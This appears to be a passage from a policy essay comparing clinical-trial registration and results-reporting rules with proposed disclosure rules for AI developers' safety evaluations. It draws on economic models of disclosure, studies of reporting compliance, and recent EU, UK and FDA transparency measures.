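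The checklist also covers ways to make results look better without leaving out a test. A developer can test a model only with its safeguards on, which makes it look safer than it would be if someone got around them. On tests of general ability, companies have tried several variants of a model in search of a good score, or compared their model with a rival's outdated figures. Under STREAM, developers should therefore report the exact version tested, the safeguards active at the time and the number of runs. If publishing a detail would help someone build a weapon, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement instead.

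But developers fill in STREAM's checklist when they write the report, after the tests are over. A developer can honestly answer "no" to the question about registration without telling readers what else it tested.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol in which evaluators set the goals of an evaluation, design it, write a plan and register that plan before they run anything. When they publish, they report the results alongside the plan and explain each departure from it. Carro and colleagues note that the largest AI developers give little reason in their cards for their choice of tests and do not disclose whether they ran others. They demonstrate the protocol on six examples, but they think it is most valuable for small and medium-sized teams that have no established way of testing. The leading developers, whose omissions matter most, would have to adopt it voluntarily.

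### When the testing changes along the way

One objection to registration is that AI testing doesn't work like a clinical trial. A trial tests one fixed treatment, while a model keeps changing until shortly before its release. Much of the most useful testing is also exploratory. A red-teamer who notices something odd in a model's answers should follow it up right away, without waiting to amend a plan. If registration made testers stick to a list, it could make models less safe, even as it made reports tidier.

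Carro and colleagues address this by making their plan "not carved in stone, but pre-registered". Evaluators can return to an earlier stage whenever they learn something that changes their goals, as long as they record what they changed and why. COMPare treated trials in the same way, accepting a new outcome if the researchers disclosed that it was new. The red-teamer can follow every lead and report the results, labelled as coming from unplanned tests, but the developer still has to account for the tests it planned.

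This works well for tests that a developer repeats for every model, such as a standard set of biology questions, but less well for red-teaming, where the plan might include little more than how many people will spend how many hours on which risks. Even that would be useful, because readers could see whether the developer had planned 500 hours and stopped after 50.

A developer could also abuse a log of changes by registering 100 vague tests and dropping most of them with a stock explanation, so that readers learn nothing. The date of each change also matters, because dropping a test for being badly designed is reasonable if nobody has seen the score yet but suspicious if the score was bad.

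A registration date is weaker evidence that a plan came before the results in AI than in medicine. A clinical trial takes months or years to produce results, so a plan registered before the first patient enrols almost certainly came before them. An AI developer can run a test in an hour, look at the score and then register the test. Developers could register the plan before the final version of the model exists, although earlier versions would still give them a good idea of what to expect. An outside evaluator could also hold some of the tests and run them itself.

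Publishing the questions in advance would let a developer train its model to answer them. The public plan can instead give only the subject of each test, the number of questions and the scores that would cause concern.

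## Why reports come late: incentive models and what sponsors say

Late and missing reports have two main explanations. A company or university may hold back results because they are bad, or it may never finish the report because nobody is paid to write it. Evidence supports both explanations, and each calls for a different kind of deadline.

### Why silence should look bad

In theory, hiding bad results shouldn't work. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a seller who can withhold information about a product, and found that buyers will assume anything withheld is unfavourable. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made much the same argument.

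Suppose three companies have tested their products and got safety scores of 9, 6 and 3. Buyers know the three scores but not which company got which, and they will pay a price equal to the score they expect a product to have. A company can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't fake one.

- If all three stay silent, buyers expect the average, which is 6. The company with the 9 can do better by publishing.
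- Buyers now know that the two silent companies have a 6 and a 3, so they expect 4.5. The company with the 6 publishes too.
- Only the company with the 3 is still silent. Buyers can work out its score, so it gains nothing by hiding it.

Economists call this unravelling. If it worked in practice, nobody would need a disclosure law, because every company except the worst would publish and buyers could infer that the silent one was the worst. If customers marked down every AI model that came without a safety report, a developer with good results would also lose money by waiting even two weeks to publish.

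But in the 2019 American count, more than a third of the trials due to report had no results, so something in the argument must be wrong.

### Where the argument breaks down

One problem is that publishing has a downside for the company, which Robert Verrecchia added to the theory in 1983. Suppose publishing takes away 2 points in the example above. The company with the 9 still publishes, because it keeps 7. The company with the 6 would keep only 4, less than the 4.5 it gets by staying silent alongside the company with the 3. So a company with a decent result also stays silent, and buyers can't tell it from the worst one. Publishing might take staff time, or it might reveal information that helps a competitor, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence.

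Buyers may also not know whether a company has any results to hide, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose only six of 12 companies have tested their products, and two scored 9, two scored 6 and two scored 3. The untested products would score 6 on average. The four companies with a 9 or a 6 publish. The other eight stay silent, six with no results and two with a 3, and their average is 5.25. Buyers therefore pay the two companies with bad results 5.25 instead of 3, because they can't distinguish them from companies that never ran a test.

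Readers of AI safety reports are usually in this position, since developers rarely publish their test plans. Trial registration removes much of the doubt.

The theory also holds only if readers are suspicious, and many people are too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. One player, the sender, had private information and decided whether to reveal it. The other, the receiver, then acted on whatever the sender had revealed. The researchers also asked each player what they expected the other to do.

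Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. In the three-company example, a buyer who assumes a silent company is average pays 6 for a product worth 3.

We can't infer from a laboratory game how badly doctors or software buyers would misjudge silence, because they have more experience and more at stake than the players. But they also get little feedback that might correct them. A doctor who prescribes a drug without seeing its failed trials may never find out that those trials took place.

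### What a registry does to the incentive to test

The older models start with a company that may already have results. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, asked how disclosure rules affect whether a company runs a trial at all. They focused mainly on drugs already on sale, for which many trials are optional.

In one incentive model, doctors start with some confidence that a drug is as good as its competitors. The company that makes the drug can pay for a trial, which either settles the question or is inconclusive. The company can hide the result but not invent one, and it earns more when doctors have more confidence in the drug.

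Here is an example with invented numbers. Doctors are 50% confident that a drug works, and a trial has an 80% chance of settling the question. The result will therefore be good 40% of the time, bad 40% of the time and inconclusive 20% of the time. The company's profit grows with the square of doctors' confidence: it is zero at 0% confidence, $50 million at 50% and $200 million at 100%.

With no rules, the company publishes only a good result. Out of 100 such trials, doctors would hear nothing about 60, of which 40 were bad and 20 inconclusive. The drug is as good as its competitors in half of the inconclusive trials, or 10 of the 60 unpublished ones. A sceptical doctor who expects a trial and hears nothing should therefore be only 17% confident that the drug is as good as its competitors, which leaves the company with a profit of about $6 million.

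The formulas in the paper then give the most that the company would be willing to pay for a trial, in millions of dollars:

| Rules | Sceptical doctors | Trusting doctors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 60 |
| Compulsory registration only | 33 | 33 |
| Compulsory registration and a results database | 40 | 40 |
| Results database only | 90 | 60 |

Compulsory registration works badly on its own, because the company still publishes only good results and now has less reason to run a trial. If it doesn't run one, doctors can see that from the registry, so they stay 50% confident and the company keeps its $50 million. If it runs one and publishes nothing, doctors suspect a bad result and their confidence falls to 17%.

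Adding a results database solves the problem of selective reporting, even if posting results is voluntary. A company with an inconclusive result will post it, because doctors would otherwise assume the result was bad. Only bad results are then missing, so doctors can infer that a missing result is bad and learn as much as they would if posting were compulsory. However, companies run fewer trials. A trial gives the company a 40% chance of $200 million and a 20% chance of $50 million, for an expected value of $90 million, compared with $50 million for not testing. The company would therefore pay at most $40 million for a trial, about half of what it would pay with no rules.

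Dahm and colleagues also explain why companies ignored voluntary registries. Registering a trial only lets doctors know that there is a result to ask about, so a company does better by saying nothing about the trial until it has a good result.

A results database without a registry looks best if doctors are sceptical. Sceptical doctors treat any silence as a bad result, even from a company that never ran a trial, so not testing becomes very expensive. This works only if doctors expect a trial. If they don't, the $90 million and the $78 million in the table both fall to $60 million. If doctors are trusting, the database changes nothing. Given the laboratory results, a policy that relies on readers being sceptical would be risky.

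In some markets, the combination of registration and results could stop testing altogether. If complete confidence were worth only $100 million, profit would rise in proportion to confidence, and a trial would bring in $50 million on average (40% of $100 million plus 20% of $50 million). The company earns the same amount without testing, so it would have no reason to run even a free trial. Dahm and colleagues doubt that this happens often, because a few very successful drugs earn most of the money. They cite an estimate that the top tenth of new drugs accounted for 52% of the value of all new drugs.

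They also found that the lost trials would mostly be of drugs that doctors were already fairly sure were good or bad. These include "seeding trials", which companies run more to influence what doctors prescribe than to learn anything. Losing such trials does little harm, and the paper gives qualified support to compulsory registration with a results database.

AI developers have reasons to test that this incentive model leaves out, such as finding faults before customers do. The disincentive would probably be strongest for optional tests that could bring only bad news, such as a new way of measuring whether an AI model helps people build weapons. If a law set a deadline for publishing every test result but didn't require any particular test, some developers might skip such tests.

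### Work that nobody is paid to finish

The other explanation is inertia, which can delay reports even when no one is hiding anything. In *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data*, Fagan separates large commercial trials, where a company may have billions of dollars at stake, from the many small academic ones, and blames inertia for delays in the small trials. By the time results are due, the grant has run out and the staff have left, but someone still has to clean the data, fill in the tables and correct the errors.

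Researchers get little in return for posting trial results. It doesn't count as a publication and usually doesn't help them win the next grant. Fagan cites an estimate that entering one trial's results takes 40 hours, which would cost $2,400 to $3,200 at a freelance medical writer's rates. Johns Hopkins charges about $2,200 more in administrative fees to close a trial. These sums are small compared with the cost of a trial, but they are hard to find when there is no budget for them.

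A fine doesn't provide the missing money, and Fagan worries that it could discourage researchers from starting trials. The proposed alternative is to pay $3,000 to $5,000 for each complete set of results, which would cost roughly $3 million to $10 million a year for 1,000 to 2,000 sets. Insurers, drug companies and AI developers would cover some of this by paying for access to the data in a form their software could use.

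Fagan's account is plausible, but it rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on hypothetical researchers. Surveys of universities and hospitals offer some support. *Clinical trial registration and reporting* (Mayo-Wilson, Heyward and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the administrators of academic accounts on the American registry as the stricter 2017 rules were taking effect. It got usable answers for 366 of 783 accounts, and those 366 held 85% of the studies.

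Only 35% of the accounts had a policy on reporting results. Among the 287 that assigned staff to the registry, the median staffing was 0.08 of a full-time job, or about three hours a week. With no other work, that is enough time to enter results for about four trials a year at 40 hours each. This might be enough for a small college, but accounts with at least 100 studies had a median of only 0.42 of a job. Researchers do much of the work themselves, yet most policies on registration did not cover what happens when a researcher leaves. Only one organisation had ever penalised a researcher for failing to comply.

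The survey probably understated the problem, since 87% of the largest accounts took part but only 32% of the smallest. But Mayo-Wilson and colleagues asked about staff and policies, not about why particular results were late. A university with three hours of staff time a week for the registry could also have researchers who would rather not publish a failed trial.

Conditions have since improved. Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, surveyed earlier respondents again in 2023 and got 162 replies. By then, 68% had a policy on reporting results, and median staffing had risen to half a full-time position.

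Some of that rise comes from who replied. Every major cancer centre took part in the second survey, and these centres have more money and staff than most. But the share with a policy also rose within each group, from 54% to 81% for cancer centres and from under 30% to 59% for the rest.

More staff may also improve reporting. Keyes and colleagues mention that the Medical University of South Carolina increased compliance by 98% in a year after it hired a full-time registry administrator and changed its procedures. Johns Hopkins improved after it hired three people and adopted a formal policy. Both made several changes at once, while public pressure on universities was growing, so it is hard to know how much the hiring contributed.

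### Telling the two explanations apart

Drug companies report more promptly than any other sponsors, even though they have the most money to lose from bad results. In the 2019 American count, companies reported 50% of their trials on time, compared with 34% for universities and other non-government sponsors (University of Oxford, 2020). The most experienced sponsors reported 66% on time, and those with very few trials reported 21%. This is what one would expect if the main cause of delay were a lack of staff and routine, rather than bad results.

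Concealment may still explain why particular trials go unreported. Companies that missed the deadline were less likely than other late sponsors to report at all, which could mean that a minority chose to withhold their results. A lack of staff is also an unlikely explanation for the five unpublished trials of the antidepressant vilazodone, because the company published its two positive trials and presumably could have written up another.

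Limited time could explain why favourable results come out sooner, although the pattern seems to suggest concealment. A researcher with time to write up only one of two trials will probably choose the one a journal is more likely to accept. The negative trial then waits because writing it up is unrewarding, even if the researcher has no wish to hide it.

The leading AI developers can afford to hire people to write reports, but they may still leave a report unfinished because they have put their staff on more profitable work. That would fit the interviews by Reuel and colleagues, in which developers gave some disclosures low priority.

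Developers also face a tighter schedule. A trial sponsor has a year after collecting the last data to report results, while a developer that wants to publish at launch must finish the tests and the report before releasing the product. OpenAI kept testing Deep Research after launch, and Google hurried to open Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its users. Both actions are consistent with launch pressure, but they are weak evidence about motives, because a company with bad results would also have reason to blame the schedule.

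### What a fine has to outweigh

Another example with invented numbers illustrates the pressure to launch. Suppose a developer can release a model now or wait two weeks until its safety report is ready. Releasing early brings in an extra $3 million a day in profit, or $42 million over the two weeks. The law caps the fine for a late report at $1 million, the same cap that California's new AI transparency law, SB 53, sets for each violation. If the developer thinks it has a 10% chance of being fined, the expected penalty is at most $100,000.

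The developer gains 420 times what it expects to lose. Better enforcement wouldn't change the decision, because even if the developer were sure to be fined, the $1 million fine would be less than 3% of the gain. With a 10% chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $420 million to outweigh the gain. The same problem arises if the developer is hiding results that would cost it $42 million in sales.

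But the calculation assumes that the developer can publish on time only by postponing the launch. Suppose it could instead have the report ready by hiring a few more people for $200,000. Being late would then save only $200,000, which is less than the expected fine of $300,000 (a 30% chance of paying $1 million), so the developer would do better to hire them. A capped fine that is too small to delay a launch can therefore still be large enough to get a developer to hire the staff it needs. Damage to the company's reputation would add to the penalty in either case.

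Keyes and colleagues put the maximum American fine at $14,724 per trial per day, or about $5.4 million for a year's delay. By this logic, if reporting costs around $5,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the full fine should be enough to make a university report on time. Perhaps the universities that reported late thought the chance was even lower, since the FDA had not fined anyone when researchers made the 2019 count. Or Fagan may be right that a researcher with no budget can't respond to a threat, however large.

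Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, argue that very high fines can backfire when the offence is hiding information. Stricter enforcement makes companies report more honestly, but it also reduces what they gain from testing, so some will test less. In one of their examples, the best policy lets some companies get away with hiding results, because otherwise they would not have looked for them. This argument departs from the usual advice since the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, which is to save on inspections by setting a very high fine and catching few offenders.

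Inspections also increase what a company earns if it hides bad results and escapes detection, because the public trusts a product more when inspectors look for problems and find none. Dahm and colleagues show that under some conditions, a regulator that inspects more often must also raise the fine to keep companies honest. This is a theoretical result, not evidence from real regulators, and it applies to companies that are free not to test. If a law required certain safety tests before release, a developer couldn't avoid bad results on those tests by not running them.

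The design of the deadline matters as much as the fine. If developers are hiding bad results, the date must be the same whatever the results are, and a developer must not be able to move it by calling a release "experimental". If they are short of time, it would help to require a short report of the main results at launch and the full report on a fixed date soon afterwards. A developer that is only short of time could easily meet the first deadline, since it needs those results to decide whether the model is safe to release.

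## What changed after reporting became mandatory

The incentive models predict that a reporting rule will lead companies to report more results and may deter them from running some tests. Researchers have mostly examined the effects of such rules in practice through before-and-after studies, which compare trials from the years before a rule with trials from the years after it. The main weakness of this design is that other things change in the same years, and a simple comparison can't separate their effects from the rule's.

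Suppose sponsors published 60% of their failed trials before a law took effect and 80% afterwards, while sponsors of similar trials that the law exempted went from 60% to 75% over the same period. The law probably added only about 5 of the 20 percentage points. Without a comparison group like this, the best clue is timing, because a slow change in attitudes is unlikely to produce a jump in the weeks around a deadline.

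### The medical journals' 2005 rule

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members' journals would stop publishing trials missing from public registries. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, a registry had to be free to search and run by a non-profit body, and only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified at the time. If a trial began enrolling patients on or after 1 July 2005, researchers had to register it before the first patient joined. They had until 13 September that year to register trials already under way.

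Zarin and colleagues found that the number of entries on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73% between May and October that year. The registry had been open for five years by then, and no earlier push had produced a similar rise. Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, recalls that companies and researchers had at first resisted registration because they feared it would be a burden and would stifle competition.

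The rule worked quickly because it made registration a condition of publication, which sponsors already wanted. A company needs journal articles to persuade doctors to prescribe its drug, and academics need them for their careers. Registering a trial is a small burden by comparison. Editors could also enforce the rule easily, by asking for a registration number and rejecting the paper if there wasn't one. A regulator that wants to fine someone has to find the breach, prove it and perhaps defend the fine in court. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a cloud platform or a large customer that refused to take a model until its safety report was public.

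Much of the 73% was a backlog of trials already under way. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports a similar peak around September 2005 in Japan's main registry for academic trials, but registrations then fell below 40 a month and stayed there for about two and a half years. They were still that low more than a year after April 2007, when registration became a condition of applying for some Japanese government research grants. So making registration a condition of something researchers want doesn't always produce a surge. In this case, perhaps only some researchers were applying for those grants.

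Compliance was also much better at the journals that made the rule than at those that adopted it. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* examined randomised trials published in November 2010. In the committee's own journals, 38 of 39 articles gave a registration number. In other journals that followed the committee's guidelines, 95 of 190 did. Some articles left out the number of a registered trial, but even after a search of the registries, 64% of trials in all the journals following the guidelines were found to be registered, compared with 52% in the rest.

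A registration number doesn't show when the trial was registered. Researchers who register after seeing their results can enter whichever outcome worked best, and the entry will then match the article. The 2005 rule let ongoing trials register late. New trials were supposed to register in advance, but 2016 research cited in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) found that compliance remained low even in high-impact journals.

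The editors' rule also didn't require anyone to report results, so a sponsor could register a trial on time and never write it up if they disliked the outcome.

### Large heart trials before and after registration

If researchers used to pick their main outcome after looking at the data, registration should make favourable results rarer. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) tested this on 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so missing trials are less likely to distort the comparison.

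| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

The fall is far too large to be likely by chance. The best evidence that registration contributed to it is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to call that their main outcome, about half the later trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier 57%.

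Kaplan and Irvin tested several rival explanations. The later trials compared the treatment with a placebo about as often as the earlier ones did (64% versus 60%), so the treatments were not being tested against stronger alternatives. Drug companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, but company influence would be expected to produce more favourable results, not fewer.

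Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients kept improving, so a new treatment had less to add. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while individual researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. The NHLBI may prefer to fund trials where the answer is uncertain.

The outcomes that trials measured also changed. About half the earlier trials measured outcomes such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve more easily than it can prevent deaths. But this can't explain most of the fall, because the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables that counted deaths, strokes, heart attacks and similar events show it too. Roughly 7 of 14 of those trials showed a benefit before 2000, and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

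A bigger problem is that "registered" here means registered before publication. Of the 25 later trials, 18 received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and several had already been running for years. Registration can't have bound those researchers at the start, although a private plan may have. And because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, these data can't be used to separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, and it would be a mistake to quote their figures as evidence that it did.

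### Drugs approved before and after the 2007 law

Two overlapping research teams compared the FDA's files with journal articles for drugs approved between 2005 and 2014, as Turner's group had done for antidepressants. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* (Phillips, Desai and colleagues, 2017) covered heart disease and diabetes, and a study by Zou and colleagues covered neurological and psychiatric conditions. Both teams split the trials into those subject to FDAAA, the 2007 reporting law, and those too early for it to apply.

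| | Heart and diabetes, before | Heart and diabetes, after | Neurology and psychiatry, before | Neurology and psychiatry, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 105 | 78 | 101 | 41 |
| Registered | 70% | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| Results in the registry | 28% | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Not positive, according to the FDA | 25 | 7 | 29 | 6 |
| – published accurately | 2 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| – published with a rosier conclusion | 15 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
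| – not published | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Selective reporting fell. Across both studies, companies had either not published or too favorably presented 40 of the 54 trials with disappointing results from before the law (74%), but only 3 of the 13 from after it (23%). *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* covered 165 trials behind high-risk heart devices approved up to 2020. It found that the share of trials registered also rose after the law, from 50% to 98%, and that the share with results in the registry rose from 15% (7 of 48) to 84% (98 of 117).

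It is less certain how much of this was due to the law. There were only 13 disappointing trials, and one company can be responsible for several of them. The heart drug dronedarone and the diabetes drugs insulin detemir and pramlintide accounted for most of the misreported heart and diabetes trials. In one pramlintide trial, the drug failed on its planned measure, blood sugar control after 52 weeks, but the article reported success at 13 weeks. If the companies behind these drugs had not been among the applicants before 2007, the improvement would have looked much smaller.

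There were also fewer disappointing trials to hide. The FDA judged 76% of the earlier heart and diabetes trials positive, compared with 91% of the later ones. This may be a side effect of how the researchers chose their sample. A trial that ended after December 2007 could be included only if the FDA approved the drug by the end of 2014, and a drug approved that quickly has probably had few failed trials.

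Neither study had a comparison group, and the journals' rule had taken effect only two years before the law. Court cases were also forcing companies to reveal unfavourable data on well-known drugs such as the antidepressant paroxetine. The journals' rule could explain the rise in registration, but it did not require anyone to post results. Of the changes, the jump from 10% to 100% in the registry is therefore the one the law is most likely to have caused.

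Even that figure comes from a sample favorable to the law. Companies funded all of the neurology and psychiatry trials, the FDA had already seen the results, and the drugs had been approved. In the wider American count, which included universities and small sponsors, only 41% of trials reported on time. The law also had less effect on whether trials reported on time than on whether they reported at all. In the neurology and psychiatry group, 32 of the 41 later trials had results in the registry within 30 days of the drug's approval, the deadline Zou and colleagues used, so about a fifth were late.

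Both studies examined whether a drug worked, not how articles reported its harms, so the improvement may not carry over to AI safety reports.

### New timing rules in the EU and the UK

The EU opened a new trials database, the Clinical Trials Information System, in January 2022. Sponsors could defer publication of key documents, and for some trials they could keep the protocol private for up to seven years after the trial ended. In October 2023, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the database, decided to abolish these deferrals.

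EMA's *Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023) gives mostly practical reasons. The deferral system was complicated to run and raised worries about data security, and sponsors who did publish often blacked out so much that the documents were of little use. The agency offered a trade: sponsors would lose the option to defer but would have far fewer documents to publish. The new rules took effect on 18 June 2024, and EMA's *CTIS Bitesize Talk* (2024) sets out the timing:

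| Document | Phase 2 to 4 trials | Phase 1 and similar trials, adults only |
|---|---|---|
| Trial protocol | When the first country decides on the application | 30 months after the trial ends |
| Summary of results | As soon as the sponsor submits it | 30 months after the trial ends |
| Full clinical study report, if there is one | As soon as the company submits it | As soon as the company submits it |
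| Most other documents | Never | Never |

For most trials, the protocol now comes out years earlier than it could have under a deferral. Some early-stage protocols will come out later than before, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra, but the sponsor can't extend the wait. A fixed delay for a defined type of trial is easier to police than a flexible one because anyone can work out when the protocol is due. It also leaves sponsors little room to choose a convenient label, as AI developers did with "experimental" and "preview".

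The change reduced openness about older trials. If a sponsor applied before 18 June 2024, the database no longer shows the trial's documents, even those that were already public, unless the sponsor later files certain kinds of amendment.

The United Kingdom made reporting a legal duty on 28 April 2026. *Clinical trials regulations* (Collett, 2026) explains that sponsors of medicine trials must register each trial before the first participant consents, or within 90 days of approval if that comes sooner. They must also publish a summary of results within 12 months of the trial's end, wherever in the world it ends. Before this, the authorities knew of no results in a public registry for about two-thirds of UK studies that finished in 2023.

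The British deadline applies whether or not the medicine is approved, so a failed drug gets no extra time. Phase 1 trials that involve only healthy volunteers get an automatic 30-month deferral. Sponsors of other trials must request a deferral, justify it and renew it every 30 months, up to a total of ten years. Under the Health Research Authority's *Publishing trial results*, a link to the sponsor's own website, a common loophole, doesn't count. The results must be in every registry where the sponsor registered the trial.

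Breaking the rules is now an offence. The regulator can also refuse to approve a sponsor's new trials until the sponsor has reported its overdue results, and this power may matter more. Like the journals' rule, it withholds something the sponsor wants. There is no evidence yet on how well this power works, because even a trial that ended on the day the law took effect has until April 2027 to report.

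### Regulators that publish their own files

A regulator can also publish the results it already has instead of waiting for the company to do so. Under a policy adopted in 2014, the EMA publishes the detailed trial reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine, with personal data and commercial secrets removed. It suspended most of this work in 2018, during its move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in 2023. Under this policy, the company can't choose which results become public, but publication depends on the regulator having enough time and staff.

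The FDA tried something similar with its complete response letters, which it sends to companies to explain why it will not approve a drug. It used to publish a letter only if it later approved the drug. In July 2025 it published more than 200 letters. In September it released another 89, on applications that were pending or withdrawn, and promised to publish future letters promptly.

The FDA had good reason to think that companies were leaving out information. FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) cites a 2015 internal analysis, which found that companies announcing a rejection did not mention 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. Investors and patients who read only the announcements would have missed most of the reasons for the rejection, though some of the omitted concerns were presumably minor and a press release is shorter than a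 regulator's letter.

On 21 April 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition for an unnamed drug company, calling the FDA's releases of rejection letters "unlawful", according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*. The FDA then paused the releases and confirmed the pause to Fierce Biotech in July.

Eva Temkin, a lawyer at another firm, Arnold & Porter, argued that the FDA's own regulations forbid it to reveal even that an application exists before the drug is approved, with a narrow exception for applications that are already public. Temkin also argued that changing this practice without first consulting the public, as the FDA had done, would violate the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how US agencies make rules. Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*, reports both arguments.

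The objection is serious, partly because the FDA asked Congress in April for clearer powers to publish the letters. One analyst quoted by Eglovitch said this might mean the agency doubted its existing powers. Companies also had a fair complaint about how the FDA carried out the policy. The petition listed letters in which the FDA had failed to black out confidential details, and Capricor Therapeutics said the agency had published its letter without warning and misread its data. A rule that gave companies notice and time to propose redactions would address much of this without keeping the letters secret.

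The argument that an application's existence is a secret is weaker in practice. The FDA estimates that companies or others have already disclosed about 96% of filings for new drugs (Studna, 2026, *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*).

Since then the policy has been erratic. The FDA posted 14 more letters on 10 July, days after confirming the pause (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*). In early October it described disclosing the letters as a standing practice, and it had planned to propose a formal rule that month (RAPS, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*). But by 12 November the disclosures appeared to be on hold (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

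While the policy lasted, at least one company changed what it disclosed. When the FDA rejected a rare disease drug in February 2026, its developer, Disc, published the rejection letter with its own announcement. Disc's chief executive told investors that the company was "proud to be part of" the new standard, according to BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. A company that expects the letter to become public anyway gains little by withholding it, and can choose the date by publishing it first.

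### What disclosure costs companies

The industry's best argument against these rules is that a company pays for a trial and its rivals learn from it for free. Suppose a company spends $100 million and finds that its drug damages the liver, in a way that two rivals' drugs probably would too. If it has to publish, each rival can cancel its own $100 million trial. Fewer patients get hurt and the rivals save $200 million, but the first company gets none of that money. A company that expects this may wait for another to run a trial first.

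The economist Joshua Krieger found in a 2021 study that drug companies were much more likely to drop a project after a competitor's similar project failed. The FDA treats this effect as an argument for publishing. In its request for wider powers, it said that disclosing why it rejected a drug "could help others prevent similar deficiencies" in their own programmes, as quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s 2027 budget proposes permanent rare disease vouchers, easier entry to clinic*. Both sides describe the same effect but disagree about whether the first company should have to bear the cost.

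European regulators have accepted part of the industry's case. The EMA considers the dose and duration of treatment in early trials commercially confidential because publishing them could harm a sponsor's patent applications or competitive position, so adult phase 1 trials get a 30-month wait. By phase 3, rivals usually know what a company is working on, so the case for secrecy is weaker.

Disclosure may also make companies more guarded with their regulator. Temkin, a lawyer who represents the industry, reported "a lot of retrenchment" in meetings between drug companies and the FDA, and more worry about what the minutes would contain. This is one person's impression, but the risk exists wherever an inspector depends on people speaking freely, as METR does at Anthropic.

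It is harder to find out whether mandatory disclosure has reduced the number of trials, an effect that the incentive model by Dahm and colleagues predicts for optional disclosure. Registry counts can't be used for this, because compulsory registration raises the number of registered trials even if sponsors are running fewer. The surge in 2005 therefore doesn't show whether the companies' fears were justified. A study would have to count trials from another source, such as applications to ethics committees, and compare the types of trial that a rule covers with those it exempts.

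Any such cost must be weighed against the value of the results, which can be very large when they are unfavorable. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, one of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, reported that a widely used combination of hormones increased the risk of heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic analysis estimating that this research returned about $140 for every dollar spent. Few trials are that valuable, and this one was publicly funded, whereas a company selling the hormones would have had a strong reason to withhold the same result.

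## Reminders, public naming and fines: tests of enforcement

Under the 2007 law, American trial sponsors reported more results, but many still missed the deadline. The government can remind late sponsors, name them in public, fine them or withhold their grants. Only reminders seem to have been tested in a randomised trial, the most reliable way to find out whether a measure changes what sponsors do.

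### A randomised trial of email reminders

Maruani and colleagues published the trial in the BMJ, a medical journal, in 2014. They chose phase 4 trials that had stopped recruiting patients and had at least one American site, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Results Reporting Improved with Email Reminders* (2014). All were subject to the reporting law but had not complied with it. The registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Posting of Basic Results of Clinical Trials*, lists 379 enrolled trials.

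The researchers picked some of these trials at random and emailed a personalised reminder, disguised as a survey, to whoever was responsible for reporting each one. They pointed out that the trial's primary completion date had passed more than a year earlier and asked why there were no results on the registry.

| Trials with results posted | Reminder | No reminder |
|---|---|---|
| After three months | 19% | 13% |
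| After six months | 24% | 14% |

The reminder therefore raised the reporting rate by about 10 percentage points in six months, or one extra set of results for every ten emails. That is good value, because the emails cost almost nothing to send. But 86% of the trials in the comparison group still had no results, so the reminders reduced the number of missing results by only about an eighth.

If the two groups were about the same size, the difference at three months is small enough to be due to chance. The difference at six months is probably not due to chance, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 points.

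Without the comparison group, the reminder would have looked more than twice as effective as it was, because an evaluator would have credited it with all 24% when 14% would have reported anyway. Almost all the other evidence on enforcement has the same problem, because regulators and campaigners choose sponsors who are already late and rarely leave a similar group alone for comparison.

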